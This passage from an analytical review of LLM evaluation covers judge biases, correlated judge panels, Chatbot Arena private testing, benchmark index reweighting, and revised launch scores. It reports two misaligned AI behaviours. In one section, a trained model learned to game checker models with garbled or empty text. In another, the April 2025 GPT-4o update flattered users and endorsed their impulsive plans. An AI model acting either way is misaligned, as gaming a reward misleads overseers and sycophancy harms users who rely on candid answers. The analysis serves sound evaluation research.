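The difference comes largely from how the two tests treat ties. A tie can be correct on MT-Bench, where people called some pairs a tie, but it always counts as a mistake on LLMBar, where one answer is always better. In a win rate, where a tie counts as half a win, the same procedure averages the results from the two orders. Under the extended Bradley–Terry formula, two equal models would get 50% each, whatever the position bias. The LLMBar result is therefore a reason not to trust individual verdicts that change with the order, but not a reason to use only one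 order when comparing models.

Length control estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as its opponent's. An evaluator fits a formula with a length term, like the one above, then sets the length difference to zero. With the 0.163 estimate, a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer would need a raw win rate of 54% to get a corrected win rate of 50%.

Ayyagari corrected two surprising AlpacaEval results for answer length. Before the correction, all three judges preferred Qwen3-235B to Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter. Afterward, the winner depended on the judge and the correction method. The judges still preferred Qwen3-Next-80B to the larger Qwen3-235B under every method, so length doesn't explain that preference.

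A longer answer may be better because it is more complete, so removing the whole effect of length also removes credit for completeness. Soumik separated length from completeness by padding some answers with filler and cutting others short. Three of the five judges favoured the padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter versions. All five usually favoured the longer answer when it was the complete one. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts for any of their 21 judges. However, they used ordinary MT-Bench answers, where length and quality aren't separated, so the padding test is better evidence about bias.

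### Panels and rotating judges

Asking several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, their votes contain as much information as this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.206, so together the judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of judges would provide as much evidence as five independent ones. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found that judges still shared errors when they differed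 in model family, prompt style or training seed, so choosing judges from different companies does not make their errors independent.

Repeated votes from one judge add even less. Yang and colleagues found error correlations above 0.94 when they sampled the same Qwen3 judge several times. Five votes from the smallest Qwen3 judge raised its accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Repetition makes the verdict more consistent. In Yagubyan's data, a majority of 11 votes matched the majority of 50 about 95% of the time, but this doesn't show whether the majority of 50 was right.

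Rotating the judges gives the benefit of a panel at a lower cost. Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of allocating five judge calls to each MT-Bench question, and recorded how often the top model differed from the one ranked first using the full data from all five judges.

| Use of the five calls | Different top model |
|---|---|
| One judge scores five answers | 51% |
| A random judge scores each of five answers | 33% |
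| All five judges score one answer | 27% |
| Each judge scores one of five answers | 20% |

With rotation, every judge contributes equally, so each judge's average strictness or leniency towards a model cancels out relative to the panel. The calls also cover five different answers, which reduces the noise from sampling the model. The remaining 20% is unsurprising because the full panel's top two models were almost tied.

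Rotation can only reproduce the panel's opinion more cheaply. If all five judges overrate formatted answers, so will the rotated score.

### A different judge for testing

A model may learn to exploit the mistakes of a judge that also supplies its training reward, so Plaut used separate evaluators for training and testing. Huang and colleagues show that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers isn't enough protection. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and used a small language model to review the answers that the rule-based checker had rejected. This raised the average test score from 55.0% to 57.3%. Fine-tuning the reviewing model made it better at recognising correct answers, but training with the fine-tuned version reached only 55.6% at its best.

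Some checkers, models fine-tuned to grade answers, gave high rewards to wrong answers that contained particular patterns, and the model being trained learned to produce those patterns. Huang and colleagues detected this by having GPT-4o grade the same answers separately. In their tests, empty characters and garbled text easily fooled every checker that wrote out its reasoning, whether or not it had been fine-tuned for checking. Checkers that gave a verdict directly were much harder to fool, and training with one of them showed no sign of this problem.

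## What happened on public leaderboards and in model releases

A model trained on its users' approval can exploit their biases, just as a model trained on a judge's verdicts can exploit the judge's mistakes. If the developer then uses the same approval to decide whether to release the model, it is unlikely to catch the problem. OpenAI had this problem with ChatGPT in April 2025. That episode and the three below involve widely used systems but mostly lack controlled comparisons, so they are better evidence that a measure failed than of why it failed.

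### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Two days later OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

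OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the causes. The company trains its chat models with SFT and then with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. This update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

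Suppose, for example, that a flattering answer initially earns 0.10 less total reward than a candid one, and that each of three changes raises the flattering answer's reward by 0.04. The candid answer still earns more after any one or two of the changes, but after all three, the flattering answer earns 0.02 more. Testing each change separately would have missed this reversal.

The combined update also looked good in OpenAI's tests, which covered maths, coding, chat and personality, among other things. The small share of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same feedback that the update used as a reward. Such feedback can favour agreement, so the result was weak evidence of whether the answers were good for users.

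Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required before release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and decided that behaviour problems, such as hallucination or personality issues, could block a release even when the A/B results were good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to publish known limitations with each update. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

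The episode is strong evidence that a model can pass a broad set of tests and please trial users, and still behave badly enough that its developer withdraws it. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs-up reward, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its diagnosis an early assessment, and gave no results from training runs that left out one change at a time.

### Llama 4 and the best of many versions

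Human votes also determine the rankings on Chatbot Arena, where visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. When Meta announced the Llama 4 models in April 2025, it quoted an Arena score for an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, but it released a different version to the public. The experimental version had ranked second, while the released one ranked 32nd when the Arena added it.

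The Arena's operators said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and updated their policies. Meta denied inflating its scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" its benchmark results, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026).

Both ranks come from the same leaderboard, so they suggest that tuning for conversation can win many votes. They don't show which features of the answers won those votes, or whether the tuning made the model worse at anything else.

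*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million Arena comparisons involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that the Arena let a few developers test many versions privately and publish only the best score. It counted 27 private models that Meta tested in a single month before the Llama 4 release.

Picking the best of several private versions inflates a score in the same way as picking the best of several temperatures does. On the Arena's scale, a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning, and about 1,200 votes against similar opponents give a score a standard error of 10 points. If $n$ versions are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the best score exceeds the true one by an average of

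$$10\times\mathbb{E}[\max(z_1,\dots,z_n)]$$

where each $z_i$ is a standard normal variable. The second column below gives this excess in points. The last two columns assume that the versions also differ in true score, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Half of the winner's lead over the average version is then real and half is luck.

| Versions tested | Excess if all are equal | Real gain if they differ | Excess if they differ |
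|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| 27 | 20 | 14 | 14 |

An excess of 20 points implies only a small difference in quality, equivalent to winning 53% of comparisons against an equally good model. But it can move a model past several others if their scores are close.

If the Arena discards the private votes and starts again after the release, the excess disappears. If it keeps the 1,200 private votes and adds 10,800 new ones, an excess of 20 points shrinks to 2. The real gain remains in both cases, but it is a gain in appeal to Arena voters, which may not help users who want something else. These figures are not estimates for Llama 4, because Meta's 27 private models may have differed far more than assumed here, or have been versions of several models.

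Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. They also trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Because the experiment was controlled, it is good evidence that Arena data help on prompts of the same kind, but it doesn't show that any particular company trained on them.

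"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Chatbot Arena had stopped showing 205 of 243 models without announcing it, and that its official list of retired models had only 47 entries. Such removals can violate the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model and make the rankings less reliable.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each developer to a few private versions at a time, such as three. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they disclose this. The Arena's operators disputed the paper's analysis and defended private testing as a way for developers to learn which version people prefer.

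### How an index reversed the order of two models

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of the company's own test results, so it doesn't depend on public votes. In September and October 2026, the company changed the tests and weights several times, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The table gives both models' scores at their maximum effort setting, which lets a model reason longest.

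| Index version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Weight of tests with private questions or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 66 | 61 | 18% |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 | 45% |
| 5 | 49 | 57 | 60% |

On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a score of 66 for Fable 5.1, the highest it had measured at the time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives Astra's score as 61. The company's announcement of version 4.3 confirms the tie at 53. Astra thus went from five points behind to eight points ahead, although neither company had to change its model.

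The next table compares the percentage weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) published for version 4.1 in June with those in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* for version 5.

| Test | Version 4.1 | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA: professional tasks | 20 | 10 | – |
| AA-Briefcase: long business projects | – | 15 | 15 |
| τ³-Banking: customer support | 14 | – | – |
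| AutomationBench-AA: office workflows | – | 5 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench: work at a command line | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science: scientific workflows | – | – | 15 |
| SciCode: scientific programming | 8 | 10 | – |
| FrontierCode: changes to real software | – | – | 15 |
| AA-Omniscience: knowledge and hallucination | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| CritPt: physics research | 6 | 10 | 10 |
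| GDP.pdf: reasoning about long documents | – | 10 | 5 |
| GPQA Diamond: hard science questions | 6 | – | – |
| AA-LCR: reasoning over long texts | 6 | 5 | – |

(Some tests kept their place but moved to a harder or corrected edition.)

The old weights put Astra at a disadvantage because GDPval-AA and τ³-Banking made up 34% of version 4.1 of the index, and Astra did worse on both than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Version 4.3 cut their combined weight to 10%. Some of its additions also favored Astra, which scored 59.1% on the new edition of Terminal-Bench, compared with 52.0% for Fable 5.1. At a weight of 10%, this lead adds 0.7 points to Astra's index score relative to Fable 5.1's.

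Fable 5.1 still led in an interim version, 4.2. Its lead disappeared in version 4.3, which kept the same category weights but replaced two tests and improved the handling of images in a third. The changes to the tests must therefore have eliminated that lead, which fits Sha and Zhao's finding that the choice of benchmarks affected rankings more than the choice of weights. It is unclear how much of the earlier five-point gap came from reweighting.

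Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 of its index on 4 September and gave three reasons for the changes: models had almost mastered some of the old tests, the new ones were closer to real work, and private questions made the index harder to game. It had held back updates to keep the index stable during major releases, but decided that progress was too fast to wait for version 5. The announcement came one day after Astra's release, which made the scores confusing to follow. But the largest addition, AA-Briefcase, favoured Anthropic's models, so there is little sign that Artificial Analysis chose the tests to help OpenAI.

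Private questions make it harder for developers to train on the test, but also harder for outsiders to find mistakes in it. Harder questions lower scores too, so the fall in Fable 5.1's score from 66 to 49 is not evidence that Anthropic had trained on the old public tests. For version 5, Artificial Analysis kept 40 of CritPt's 70 problems, leaving out 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and 12 others scores 60% on the full set and 30% on the reduced set. A second model that solves the same problems and seven more leads it by 10 points on the full set and 17.5 on the reduced set.

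Changing the graders had a smaller effect. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that graded three of its tests and corrected a fourth. Most models' index scores moved by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points.

### What the index made of Astra's changes

Version 4.1 of the index gave Astra the same score as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a reader who saw only that score would have concluded that OpenAI had made no progress. Version 4.3 put Astra six points ahead of Sol. The separate results in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) explain both outcomes.

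- On AA-Omniscience, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%, and accuracy rose by four points. (This rate is the share of questions the model failed to get right on which it gave an answer anyway, instead of declining.)
- On AA-Briefcase, the overall rating rose by about 90 points, but the part for presentation quality fell.
- On GDPval-AA, the rating fell by about 45 points.
- On DeepSWE, a software engineering test in a separate index, the score fell from 72% to 68%.

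Something similar happened between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but so did the hallucination rate, from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the two changes cancelled out in the test's combined score. Users who check every fact might prefer the newer model, while others might prefer the older one. These comparisons cover whole releases, which may differ in pretraining as well as post-training, so they can't isolate the effect of post-training.

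Effort settings affect scores about as much as the choice of model does. The table combines version 5 scores from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* and *Claude Fable 5.1*.

| Effort | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 57 | 49 |
| Extra high | 55 | 50 |
| High | 55 | 47 |
| Medium | 52 | 43 |
| Low | 43 | 38 |

Astra's scores span 14 points across effort settings, twice the gap between its best score and Fable 5.1's. At low effort, Astra scores below Fable 5.1 at high effort. The spread also depends on the tests. From medium to max effort, Astra's scores rise five points in this version but rose only three in version 4.3.

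Fable 5.1 scores highest at its second-highest setting, but a one-point difference may be noise. The four coding and science tests have 40 to 132 tasks each. If a model scores about 50% on each test, the choice of tasks in these four alone gives its index a standard error of up to 1.5 points. The error in a comparison of two settings should be smaller, because the model attempts the same tasks at both, but it is probably still too large for a one-point difference to be meaningful.

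The index also omits much of what post-training is meant to improve. Artificial Analysis removed IFBench in June because leading models had become too hard to tell apart on it, so no remaining test is devoted to instruction following. No test in the index measures output diversity or over-refusal, though the company's separate Safety Index, launched on 1 December, covers over-refusal.

### The changing figures for GPT-6 Astra

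OpenAI published its own scores for Astra on 3 September 2026 and revised several of them within hours. Forlini reconstructed the changes from archived copies of the announcement. The figures below are percentages, and the times are US Eastern.

| Measure and model | 2:23 pm | About 5:20 pm | Next evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
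| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 78 | 83 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83 | 80.5 | 83 |
| ExploitBench (cybersecurity), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead over Fable 5.1 doubled from about 10 points to 20, then settled at 15. All of these FrontierMath scores match whole numbers of problems out of 41. If the test has 41 problems, Fable 5.1 went from 36 correct to 32 and then 34. With so few problems, the standard error of Fable 5.1's score is 5 or 6 points, so even the first version was weak evidence about the exact size of the lead.

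With the revised hallucination rates, Astra's rate is about a fifth of Sol's instead of about a third, which makes Astra look better, but the gap between them shrank from 8.0 to 7.4 percentage points. OpenAI's rate can't be compared with the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured, because the two organizations used different tests. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the technical document accompanying the model didn't even give the number of items in OpenAI's test.

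Other changes were smaller or favoured competitors. Astra's coding score rose from 57.7% to 57.9%. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Claude Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%.

OpenAI said that most scores vary by a few points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run, and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimate of how the available models perform. This explanation could account for the change to the coding score. It doesn't fit the ExploitBench change well, because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy for Sol, and OpenAI said it was considering going back to 5.5%. Random variation between OpenAI's own runs also probably didn't cause the changes to Fable 5.1's scores, since companies usually take rivals' results from published leaderboards.

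Reuel and Hardy pointed out that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions and benefit from better numbers. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the late changes, because the model and the test settings are often still changing just before a release. The archived copies show that the figures changed, but not why OpenAI preferred one result to another.

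The announcement does disclose that each score is the best result across several effort levels, which is one source of upward bias.

### One model in two harnesses

The largest difference in Astra's scores came from the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it remembers between steps. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. According to TNW, the ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, ran the model in two harnesses. With the foundation's standard harness and maximum reasoning, Astra scored 62.7%. With a second harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9% at a lower reasoning setting and a lower cost, and 96.7% with reasoning turned off.

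This comes close to a controlled comparison, because the model and the puzzles stayed the same. Much of the launch coverage mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Of that 92-point gap, 55 points remain when both models use the standard harness, and the other 37 come from changing Astra's harness and reasoning setting. A customer who can use the better harness may care most about the 99.9%, but only the 55-point gap reflects the same test conditions for both models. The foundation now plans to publish both results side by side.
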